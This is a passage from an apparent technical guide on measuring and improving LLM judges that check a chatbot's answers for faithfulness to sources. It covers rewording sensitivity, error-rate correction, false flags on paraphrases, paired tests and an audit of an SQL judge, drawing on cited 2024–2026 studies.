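Some of the judge's 32 errors in the table may be random and disappear on a second run. To find out, the office can run the judge five times on the same 200 answers with nothing changed. If it gives the same wrong verdict every time on 26 of the 32, those 26 reflect a consistent difference from the experts, which a majority vote over several runs won't remove. A vote might correct the other six.

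A second source of instability is the wording of the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewording separately from ordinary noise. Each of 25 judges evaluated 880 items four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another that asked for the same decision. In one pair, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement with itself across the two wordings. If the office's judge repeats its verdict on 97% of answers when nothing changes and on 90% after a rewording, the effect is about 7 percentage points.

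The subtraction fails for a very noisy judge. A judge that chose its verdicts by coin toss would agree with itself half the time on both identical and reworded prompts, so rewording would appear to have no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about a judge that repeats its verdicts less than 90% of the time.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, which is another argument for pass/fail verdicts. The factuality task asked whether statements were true in general, without a source, so it is only a rough guide to faithfulness.

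In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested judges that scored groundedness, which is close to faithfulness, from 1 to 5. They gave five models an original prompt and four rewordings of it, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Condition | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, five runs | 0.89 |
| Same prompt, five runs, with more randomness in the output (temperature 0.7) | 0.39 |
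| Five wordings, average of all tasks | 0.40 |
| Five wordings, groundedness | 0.69 |
| Five wordings, overall quality of a dialogue (yes/no) | 0.26 |

Groundedness was the most stable of the eight qualities in the main comparison, probably because the judge has a text to check against. The models still differed a lot, from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5.

Subasic and colleagues also report that judges are less consistent than people under the same rewordings. Ten annotators given the reworded instructions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.63. The two measures are normally close, so the human figure is uncertain. A firmer finding is that yes/no judges gave identical verdicts more often than judges with longer scales, but were less consistent after correction for chance. The office should therefore also calculate kappa between its repeated runs,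 rather than rely on the share of unchanged verdicts alone.

A practical check is to run three or four versions of the judge's instructions that the experts consider equivalent on the tuning part of the golden set. If the false-flag rate ranges from 9% to 22% across these versions, a 3-point improvement after a prompt edit may be luck.

### Correcting the measured rate of unfaithful answers

Managers will often want a single number, the share of the chatbot's answers that are unfaithful. The judge flags 56 of the 200 answers, or 28%, although only 20% are unfaithful, because its 24 false flags outnumber its 8 misses. If the office knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Let p be the true share of unfaithful answers. The judge flags 80% of these and 15% of the rest:

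```
0.28 = 0.80 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p)

p = (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20
```

The formula must give the right share here, since the error rates come from the same 200 answers. It becomes useful, and risky, on answers that no expert has labelled. If the judge flags 20% of next month's answers, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.65, or about 8%. But the false-flag rate is uncertain. If it is 10%, the corrected share is 14%, and if it is 19%, the corrected share is below 2%. If the judge flags only 12% of the answers, the formula gives a negative share, which means at least one of the error rates no longer holds.

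Godbole and Jia tested this correction on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries from six language models, with unsupported claims labelled by people. They measured the error rates of the judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on one model's claims, used them to correct the judge's estimates of the share of unsupported claims for the other five, and repeated this for each of the six. They also tried two ways of moving the threshold, the score below which the judge flags a claim. One made the share of flagged claims match the share that people had labelled unsupported, and the other maximised balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

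| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Correction formula | Threshold set to match the labelled share | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO (questions) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp (business data) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimate worse in three of the four parts. It assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's claims, but the rate varies. Godbole and Jia found that judges more often reject supported claims that share few words with the source, so a chatbot that paraphrases more will get more false flags. A model that rarely makes mistakes also produces too few unsupported claims to estimate the miss rate well. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the fewest errors, to estimate the rates for CNN/Daily Mail,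 the average error after correction rose to 65.6 points. They advise against calibrating on the model with the fewest errors.

Setting the threshold to match the labelled share reduced the error in all four parts. In the 200-answer example, the office would make the judge more lenient until it flagged 40 answers instead of 56. The total would then be right because false flags and misses cancel out, but the judge would probably miss more than 8 unfaithful answers. A threshold that gives a good estimate for a report to managers may therefore be a bad one for deciding which answers to hold back, and the last column shows that the reverse also holds.

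Many LLM judges return only a label and have no threshold to adjust. With such a judge, the office could use the formula, with error rates measured on its own chatbot's answers, including plenty of unfaithful ones. It is safer to have experts label a fresh random sample of both the flagged and the passed answers each time, and to scale up the results as described for the golden set. This takes some expert hours but doesn't assume that last month's error rates still apply.

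The office should also check the judge against the experts at the level it reports, whether that is single claims or whole summaries. In one set of media interview summaries that Godbole and Jia examined, people had found 19% of one model's claims unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6%, a gap of 13 points. Under the strict rule, which fails a summary for a single bad claim, people failed 49% of that model's summaries and GPT-4 Turbo failed 19%, a gap of 30 points.

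## Why judges reject accurate paraphrases, and how to test for it

In the 200-answer example, the judge wrongly flagged 24 of the 160 faithful answers, or 15%. If most of those 24 reworded the source, the judge's false-flag rate is lower than 15% for a chatbot that quotes its source and higher for one that explains it in its own words.

### More false flags when fewer words match

The main evidence comes from Godbole and Jia, who ran five judges on claims from 11 human-labelled datasets. Two were general models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three were smaller models trained for fact-checking. Godbole and Jia also calculated each claim's overlap, the share of its adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. In the running example, answer A has an overlap of 0% and the unfaithful answer B has 83%.

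They then sorted the claims for each type of task into five groups by overlap. All five judges rejected supported claims more often when the overlap was low, and passed unsupported claims more often when it was high. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap.

The paper plots these trends but doesn't give error rates for each group. Its results for two sets of news summaries give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles are about three sentences long and tend to copy from the article. The summaries of BBC articles are one sentence long and usually use new words.

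| Judge | False flags, CNN/Daily Mail | False flags, BBC | Misses, CNN/Daily Mail | Misses, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2% | 27.7% | 71.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.0% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 6.0% | 28.4% | 69.5% | 25.3% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 10.0% | 26.6% | 59.3% | 36.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 14.8% | 40.4% | 66.1% | 26.4% |

Every judge had more false flags on the BBC summaries and more misses on the others. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because about half of the BBC summaries were unfaithful, compared with 4% to 18% of each model's summaries in the other set.

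The overlap finding is also only a correlation. A claim that shares few words with its source often requires more inference, so it may be harder for anyone to judge, and the human label may be less reliable. Separating the effects of wording and difficulty requires an experiment that changes the words but keeps the meaning.

### Rewording the same summary

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran such an experiment on six automatic methods, most of which LLM judges have since replaced. They started with summaries whose errors people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the original summaries without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, shortening, using synonyms or reordering sentences. A good method's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a harmless edit.

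Several methods failed this test. SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment classifier, and two specialised models, UniEval and AlignScore, were too sensitive to harmless edits, and some scores changed more after these edits than after real corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck, another specialised model, often gave lower scores when an edit restated a fact using a negation, for example when "did not realize" replaced "mistakenly believed".

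The sixth method, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt, was the only LLM judge of the kind an office would build today. It was also the most robust. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits. This is evidence against the idea that every LLM judge just counts matching words.

The experiment doesn't show how often judges reject accurate paraphrases, because the summaries it reworded were already unfaithful. The researchers also only spot-checked the edits, so some may have changed the meaning.

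In a second experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features, such as shared word pairs and names. All six methods, including GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the summaries for which this classifier confidently predicted the wrong label. Those summaries may be harder, or the judges may rely partly on the same surface features, or both.

### How rewording distorts a comparison of two chatbots

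Suppose the office divides the 160 faithful answers in its test set into 80 that stay close to the source's wording and 80 that reword it.

| Faithful answers | Judge flags | Judge passes | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely worded | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Reworded | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Total | 24 | 136 | 15% |

The 95% confidence intervals, about 2% to 12% and 17% to 35%, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

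Now suppose the office is choosing between two chatbots. Both give unfaithful answers 20% of the time, but one copies the source and the other rewords it. The judge misses 20% of the unfaithful answers from each. It will flag these shares of their answers:

```
Copies:   0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20
Rewords:  0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.36
```

The two chatbots are equally faithful, but the rewording one looks nearly twice as bad. If the office corrects the figures using the formula from the previous section and the pooled false-flag rate of 15%, the comparison gets worse.

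| | Copies | Rewords |
|---|---|---|
| True share of unfaithful answers | 20% | 20% |
| Share that the judge flags | 20% | 36% |
| Corrected with the pooled false-flag rate | 8% | 32% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own false-flag rate | 20% | 20% |

The pooled correction subtracts too many false flags from the copying chatbot and too few from the other. The distortion grows if the judge also misses more errors in copied text, as the overlap finding suggests. If it missed 30% of the copying chatbot's unfaithful answers and 10% of the other's, the pooled correction would put their rates of unfaithful answers at about 5% and 35%.

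The office could not use this judge to identify a chatbot that makes no errors. Even if the rewording chatbot made none, the judge would still flag 25% of its answers, more than it flags for the copying chatbot, which does make errors.

An LLM judge can rate two systems very differently even when people find them about equally faithful. In ExpertQA, a dataset that Godbole and Jia examined, people found 22.1% of one system's claims and 20.3% of another's unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 52.8% of the first system's claims as unsupported and 9.8% of the second's. The first system wrote its answers before searching for sources, while the second retrieved sources and wrote from them. An answer written before the search will probably share fewer words with the sources, but Godbole and Jia didn't test whether wording caused the gap.

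### Possible causes

One possible reason judges reject accurate paraphrases is that they rely on shared wording. A model may have learned to treat wording shared with the source as a sign that the source supports the claim, because the two usually occur together.

Splitting the source can also make a judge reject accurate paraphrases. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on long documents twice, first whole and then in pieces of about 500 words, accepting a claim if any one piece supported it. Splitting raised the false-flag rate from 15.6% to 36.7% on a set of Wikipedia claims, but made almost no difference on answers from search engines (9.7% and 10.1%). Verdicts changed to "unsupported" most often when no single piece contained all the word pairs that the claim shared with the document. Current models can usually read a whole policy document at once, but a search system that gives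 the judge only some of the relevant passages could have the same effect.

A rubric can also define faithfulness too literally. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what mathematics teachers and their interviewers had said. A judge using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them for faithfulness, which its rubric defined as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information. People also rated 60 of them. The judge marked down some interpretations for going beyond what the speaker explicitly stated, even though people endorsed them, and gave top scores to sentences that echoed the transcript.

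The researchers had told the models to convey what the speaker meant without repeating the wording, so many of the sentences were interpretations rather than strict paraphrases. People also rated how well each sentence captured the intended meaning, while the judge answered a different question. The study shows how a literal reading of a rubric can conflict with human judgement, but the researchers didn't test the same sentences under a more permissive rubric. Subasic and colleagues used permissive wording in one of their groundedness prompts, which accepts information traceable "through direct mention or reasonable inference".

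Judges may also apply requirements that aren't in the rubric, such as using the source's exact term. The next section describes an audit of judges for database queries that found such invented criteria.

Finally, the experts may allow inferences that the rubric forbids, so the judge may be following its instructions correctly. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of claims about New York court decisions. One decision mentioned a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and the claim described the offence in plain English as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The benchmark labels the claim "not found" because the decision doesn't contain that description, but a lawyer might well call it an accurate paraphrase. As with common knowledge, an office that serves the public has to decide such cases in its labelling rules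 before it can count them as errors.

The evidence for these causes varies in strength, so the office should check which ones affect its own judge.

| Possible cause | Evidence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on shared wording | Correlation in five judges; experiment shows it for some specialised models, much less for GPT-4o-mini | Reword an answer that passed without changing its facts |
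| Splitting the source | Experiment with one small model | Supply the whole source and run the judge again |
| Over-literal rubric | Examples, but no controlled test | Run the same answers with a rule that allows ordinary inference |
| Invented criteria | Examples from other tasks | Compare the reason for each rejection with the rubric |
| Experts more permissive than the rubric | Individual disputed cases | Have experts relabel the rejected answers under the judge's rubric |

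More than one cause may affect the same answer. The judge's stated reason is a useful clue to the cause, but not proof. A change in the verdict after changing only one thing is better evidence.

### Why condensed answers are more exposed

Suppose the office asks its chatbot for shorter answers and gets answer E: "Report within 28 days or risk a penalty of up to £50." It is faithful to the source and less than a fifth as long as answer C, but a judge could misjudge it in several ways.

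The answer leaves out what the user must report because the question already states it. A judge that isn't given the question may find the first half too vague to verify. "Risk" conveys the same uncertainty as "may lead to", but a judge looking for the source's hedge won't find the word. "Or" replaces a whole sentence about late reports. No single sentence of the source contains both the deadline and the penalty, so a judge that expects one supporting passage may label the answer "not found".

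Longer sources make this worse. A good short answer might combine a deadline from the first page with an exception from the fourth, and splitting the source can make that claim impossible to verify. An answer that copies four paragraphs is easier for a judge to match to the source, but the reader has to combine the facts.

The link to condensed answers is partly an inference from the overlap and splitting results. The office still has reason to run its faithfulness judge on short answers separately, especially if it also uses a conciseness judge. Otherwise a developer may shorten answers to pass the conciseness check, then restore the source's wording to pass the faithfulness check.

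Condensing can also introduce real errors, so some rejections of short answers will be correct. "Report within 28 days or pay £50" is even shorter but contains the same two errors as answer B.

### Evidence that judges are too lenient

Much of the evidence that judges reject accurate paraphrases comes from older models, and even those often made the opposite error of accepting unsupported claims. Across all the datasets in Godbole and Jia, GPT-4 Turbo falsely flagged an average of 12.1% of supported claims but missed 34.1% of unsupported ones.

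The legal benchmark of Demir and Canbaz suggests that newer judges may reject few condensed restatements. It contains 3,396 claims like those lawyers put in brackets after citing a case, such as a short description of what the court held. A language model wrote the claims from the decisions, following patterns in real legal briefs, then altered some to contradict the decision or add something it doesn't contain. Seven models judged each claim against the full decision, and the table combines their verdicts.

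| True label | Judge: supported | Judge: contradicted | Judge: not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The judges rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims but accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision neither supported nor contradicted. They had the most trouble with claims that cited a relevant precedent the decision never mentioned.

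One judge can make both of these errors more often than another. Llama 3.3 70B was the worst of the seven on both, rejecting about 11% of supported claims and accepting 48.8% of absent ones. Gemini 3 Flash rejected almost no supported claims and accepted 3.7% of absent ones. Replacing a weak judge may therefore reduce both errors, whereas making the same judge more lenient would probably reduce wrong rejections but increase wrong acceptances.

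The 97.8% figure doesn't show whether newer judges still reject heavily reworded claims. The benchmark doesn't report how many words the supported claims share with the decisions, and a model that writes a claim while reading a decision may reuse much of the decision's vocabulary. The labels also come from how the claims were made, not from a separate expert check of each one. Some of the accepted "not found" claims may be defensible, like the plain-English description of the traffic offence.

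Judges can be too lenient with rewording. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied systems that rewrite conversations as short notes for an AI agent to use later. In one example, the source was a remark that someone had said Alice was promoted that morning. The stored note stated as fact that she had been given administrator status on a particular date. An agent that relied on the note could give her access she should not have.

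Kwon tested two LLM judges on 44 real rewrites, 20 of which a human labeller had marked as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% of the misleading rewrites, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. Haiku wrongly flagged none of the 24 acceptable rewrites, and Sonnet wrongly flagged one. The judges often justified passing a misleading rewrite by noting that the "core fact" had survived. On a separate set of deliberately difficult phrasings, Haiku caught 92% of the misleading rewrites, so the result depends heavily on the examples.

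These sets are small, and the author was the only labeller. When Kwon relabelled 40 items from another part of the study, the kappa between the two sets of labels was just 0.47. The prompt also asked whether a note would mislead a later reader, not whether every detail followed from the source, so a faithfulness rubric that explicitly requires hedges to be kept might catch more. Even so, the results suggest that it is risky to tell a judge to accept any rewording that keeps the main point. Under that instruction, the judge might correctly accept answer A but also accept answer B, whose main point is that late reports bring a penalty of £50.

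Indirect evidence from a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is somewhat encouraging. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used it to judge whether 200 items broke a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Rewording changed the model's verdicts no more often than rerunning it with nothing changed, which changed 6.3% of them. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59%, all in the expected direction. The model could therefore distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning in its instructions, but this doesn't show that it can do the same when comparing an answer with a source.

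### Ready-made tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the RAND Corporation for testing judges. A language model rewrites each response in several ways. The judge's verdict should stay the same in the paraphrase test, which preserves the meaning, but change in the label-flip test, where the rewrite breaks the rubric. Other tests alter the layout or length, or repeat an identical response to measure random variation in the verdicts.

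The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average scores of the four judges on the benchmarks FORTRESS (security risks), HarmBench (harmful content) and Persuade (student essays).

| Benchmark | Paraphrase | Identical response repeated | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 57.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| HarmBench | 71.7% | 68.2% | 63.3% |
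| Persuade | 60.0% | 37.5% | Not run |

On HarmBench and Persuade, judges scored higher on paraphrases than on identical responses, which suggests that paraphrasing was not their main problem there. Dev and colleagues describe the paraphrase results as the most consistently robust, but the average of 57.5% on FORTRESS is hard to call robust.

The samples are too small to be conclusive. The paper reports ten responses per test, although its HarmBench percentages are more consistent with 15. If a judge gets six out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 31% to 83%.

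The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because the tool counts a success only when the judge's verdict matches the expected label. If a judge disagreed with the label on the original response and gives the paraphrase the same verdict, the tool records a failure even though the rewording had no effect. A test of paraphrasing therefore also has to record the verdict on the original. None of the benchmarks covers faithfulness to a source, so an office would need to supply its own material.

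General tests may also be poorly suited to a particular quality. For example, padding an answer should lower its conciseness score but need not change its faithfulness. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe an AI agent that reads the judge's instructions and designs tests to fit them. They ranked 11 judge models using the agent's faithfulness tests and again using RAND's, then compared each ranking with results on the human-labelled FaithBench. The rank correlation was 0.852 for their tests and 0.100 for RAND's. Both figures are rough with only 11 models, and agreement on the overall ranking doesn't show how well either tool detects paraphrase rejection. But the gap is large enough to show that artificial tests can be a poor guide to performance on real answers.

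The system also checks each generated test in three ways that would be useful for tests written by hand:

- Does the planned change suit the quality that the judge grades?
- Did the rewrite actually make that change?
- Does the expected verdict apply to this particular text?

The second and third checks matter most for paraphrases. A model asked to reword "may lead to a penalty" could write "will be penalised", and a judge would be right to reject that change.

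### A paired test for the office's own judge

The most direct test pairs an accurate paraphrase with a near-copy in which one fact is wrong. A judge that relies on shared words will get both wrong. The office can build the test as follows:

1. Choose about 100 passages from the sources that the chatbot uses, each with a fact that readers ask about.
2. For each passage, write a paraphrase that shares few word pairs with it, and a near-copy that changes one fact. Vary the changes across numbers, conditions, negations, hedges and who has to act.
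3. Have two experts label every item under the rules for the golden set, without knowing the intended label. Rewrite or remove any item on which they disagree with each other or with that label.
4. Run the complete judge on each item separately, in random order, and repeat the run to measure random variation.
5. Calculate the overlap of each item and report the false-flag and miss rates for low, medium and high overlap.

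The result is easier to interpret if the test also includes a faithful near-copy of each passage and a paraphrase with the same wrong fact.

| | Close to the source | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "You must report a change of address within 28 days." | "You have four weeks to tell us you have moved." |
| One fact changed | "You must report a change of address within 35 days." | "You have five weeks to tell us you have moved." |

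The sentence with "35 days" overlaps 78% with the source, while the faithful paraphrase overlaps 0%. If the judge rejects the paraphrase but accepts the faithful near-copy, the wording is a likely cause. If it rejects both, the problem is something else, such as a missing passage or a rubric that is too strict about everything.

A few lines of Python can calculate the overlap:

```
import re

def pairs(text):
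    words = re.findall(r"[\w£]+", text.lower())
    return list(zip(words, words[1:]))

def overlap(answer, source):
    in_source = set(pairs(source))
    found = [p for p in pairs(answer) if p in in_source]
    return len(found) / max(len(pairs(answer)), 1)
```

This is close to the measure Godbole and Jia used. It is crude, since it treats "penalty" and "penalties" as different words, and a very long source will contain many common pairs by chance. It is good enough for sorting answers into groups but should not influence the verdict on any answer.

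The office should score each main pair as a unit, giving credit only if the judge accepts the paraphrase and rejects the altered near-copy. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything gets half of the individual items right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right.

| Accurate paraphrase | Near-copy with a wrong fact | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | None |
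| Rejects | Accepts | Reliance on shared words |
| Rejects | Rejects | Judge too strict, or source incomplete |
| Accepts | Accepts | Judge checks only the main point |

Testing a judge only on text that contains errors can make a poor judge look good. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could find errors that researchers had inserted into chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. Once the researchers accounted for these false alarms, o4-mini was better at telling good chains from bad ones. The task involved reasoning steps rather than source documents, but testing only on altered paraphrases has the same problem, since a judge that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every altered fact.

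If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 100 accurate paraphrases, the 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate is about 6% to 17%. A sample of 100 is large enough to detect a serious problem, but not to choose between two judges whose rates differ by three percentage points. If the office divides the paraphrases into smaller groups, such as unit conversions and dropped hedges, each group will contain only a handful of items, so the results are best used to decide what to read.

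Artificial pairs are also more extreme than most real answers, which mix copied and reworded text. The office should therefore also sort the faithful answers in its golden set by overlap, and have experts label more answers for any group that has too few. If the judge rejects many of the artificial paraphrases but few of the real reworded answers, the real answers better predict how it will treat the chatbot's answers. The pairs are still useful for finding which change of wording caused a rejection.

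## Choosing the prompt layout, the model and the reasoning steps

If a judge makes too many errors, the office can change the prompt, replace the model, ask for more reasoning, supply an expert's answer or add more judges. These options differ greatly in cost, and some popular ones have made little difference in recent tests.

### Separate prompts for separate qualities

Asking for faithfulness and conciseness in one prompt is convenient, but one verdict may affect the other. Researchers who study human raters call this a halo effect. An examiner who likes an essay's style may also give its argument a higher mark. A language model writes its verdicts one after another, so earlier ones can influence later ones. A judge that has just listed the repetitions in answer C might also mark it down for faithfulness, although every statement in it is correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes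 that LLM judges often confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how marking each skill in a separate call affects the correlation between marks. The test used essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which examiners mark for five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so some correlation is legitimate. Sunkavalli removed the part that essay quality and judge severity could explain, and measured the rest. When six inexpensive models marked each skill in a separate call, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory, and the greater independence it found does not show that the marks became more accurate.

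*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether LLM judges are more accurate with a separate call for each criterion or with the whole rubric in a single call. Three inexpensive models from 2026 each used both layouts to grade 1,021 texts, including student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, on several criteria. Only four of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine datasets) showed a significant difference, two in favour of each layout. Over all the datasets, the single call was 0.3 to 1.5 points more accurate, but for two of the three models the whole gain came from one set of essays.

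Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the models wrote a reason for each criterion in both layouts. The prompts put the criterion before the text to be graded, so the discount that some providers give for prompts with the same opening rarely covered the text. Putting the source first could save money when several calls use the same long source.

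Xu and colleagues tested a related change on ContextualJudgeBench by comparing two prompts. One explained all four criteria in order and left the judge to work out which of them decided between the two responses. The other named only the relevant criterion. The table shows their results averaged over 20 models; guessing would score 25%.

| Part of the benchmark | All four criteria | Relevant criterion only |
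|---|---|---|
| Conciseness, question answering | 21% | 54% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27% | 39% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 52% | 51% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 42% | 41% |
| All eight parts | 40% | 46% |

The shorter prompt greatly improved judgments of conciseness but didn't improve judgments of faithfulness. On conciseness in question answering, OpenAI's o1 raised its score from 15% to 64%. Part of this gain may be due to an easy test. Both answers in each pair were equally faithful and complete, so a judge could have done well by picking the shorter one.

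The office should therefore grade conciseness in a separate prompt, but it shouldn't expect this to make its faithfulness verdicts more accurate. Separate prompts also let the office revise one without having to validate the other again, and the conciseness prompt given earlier saves tokens because it doesn't need the source.

### A judge that invented a rule

The most detailed recent account of repairing a judge is *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026). It examines the judge at the end of a system that turns ordinary-language questions about a table of telecom customers into database queries written in SQL. The judge, a small 2024 model called GPT-4o-mini, received a description of the table, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, and decided whether the query answered the question. Analysts had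 noticed that the judge often rejected plausible queries for poor reasons.

Two authors labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged, and found 192 faithful and 42 unfaithful. The judge had flagged 148 of the faithful queries (77%) and 36 of the unfaithful ones (86%), so a flag was almost no help in telling faithful queries from unfaithful ones. Kappa between the judge's flags and the authors' labels was 0.04.

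On a second sample of 200 queries, which the paper describes as random, kappa was 0.42. This sample is a better guide to the judge's everyday performance than the first, which contained disproportionately many queries the judge had flagged. Even the second sample may be harder than usual, because another judge flagged 20% of it but only about 10% of the larger pool of queries it graded.

About two-thirds of the false flags had the same cause. One column of the table contained the grades A, B, C and D, as well as E for "other" and z for "not provided". When E or z appeared in the preview of the result, the judge treated them as invalid and rejected the query for including them, although the question did not require their exclusion. Liu and colleagues call this "grade hallucination".

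They then tried four changes to the prompt on the same 234 queries.

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | False-flag rate | Miss rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Think step by step before the verdict | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Rubric that forbids invented rules | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No preview of the result | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Flag only violations of a constraint stated in the question | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

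Every change removed most of the false flags but also made the judge miss most of the unfaithful queries. The original prompt had missed few of them because the judge flagged nearly everything. The sample also exaggerates the drop in flags, since almost any new prompt would flag fewer of the queries that were chosen because the original prompt had flagged them.

Removing the preview gave the highest kappa, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that it was the best change. It eliminated 93 of the 98 false flags that the authors had attributed to grade hallucination. The strict instruction in the last row eliminated just as many, but the judge then missed 74% of the unfaithful queries. An office that tries to protect paraphrases by telling its judge to flag only definite contradictions could get a similar result.

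Replacing the model helped much more. The next table compares four judges using the original prompt.

| Judge | Kappa, enriched sample | Kappa, second sample | False-flag rate, enriched sample | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | 77% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 4.7% | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | 3.7% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.6% | $30 |

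Qwen, an open-weight model that the company runs on its own hardware, did about as well as Opus for roughly 1/300 of the price. The $0.10 figure applies if a graphics processor costs $0.30 an hour and stays busy. An office with a few hundred answers a day would pay mostly for idle time, so a commercial service might be cheaper.

The prompt that worked best for the old judge did not work best for its replacements. Without the preview, kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.67 for Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.64 for Opus. Both drops are within the margin of error, but neither is a reason to remove the preview for a model that isn't misled by it.

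These figures come from judging SQL rather than prose, so they don't predict how often a judge would reject answer A. They also varied between databases. On financial data with cryptic column names, the false-flag rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 1.6% to 7.5% for Opus. But the same type of error recurred. For example, some judges required evidence that a value existed in the database before a query used it.

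A faithfulness judge can apply rules that aren't in its rubric in the same way. Suppose the office's system includes the date each web page was last updated in the judge's input. Given the date "2021", the judge might reject answer A as possibly out of date, although its rubric covers only whether the source supports the answer. The office should read the reasons for its judge's false flags, group them, and look for something in the input that triggers them. It should then remove any trigger that the judge doesn't need to reach a verdict.

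### Choosing a stronger model

A stronger model isn't always more expensive. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their three inexpensive models with pricier ones from the same companies. The cost rose eightfold for OpenAI's model and threefold for Google's, and hardly changed for DeepSeek's. They compared all six with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Of 27 comparisons, the inexpensive models were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 and significantly less accurate in 4. For the pricier models, the figures were 4 and 2.

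That is a small gain for the extra money. Two of the pricier models were also older than the ones they replaced, which may partly explain it. The large improvement in the SQL audit came from replacing a small 2024 model with current ones, the cheapest of which did as well as the most expensive.

Jev graded all 5,003 combinations of text and criterion for six cents, while the three inexpensive LLM judges cost between $1.84 and $20.59. A model like Jev could screen large numbers of answers, but it doesn't quote passages or give reasons, so a reviewer would have to find the faulty statement without help.

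The office should run two or three recent models at different prices on the tuning part of its golden set, with the same prompt. It may well find several good candidates, since 27 of the 54 models in *Judge's Verdict* came close to human agreement. To compare two models, it can count how often each is right on the answers where their verdicts differ. When Liu and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times and GPT-4o-mini 12 times, so GPT-5.4-mini was clearly the better judge. Where GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed, the split was only 12 to 7. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time, so the office could choose between two such models on price or speed.

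### Reasoning before the verdict

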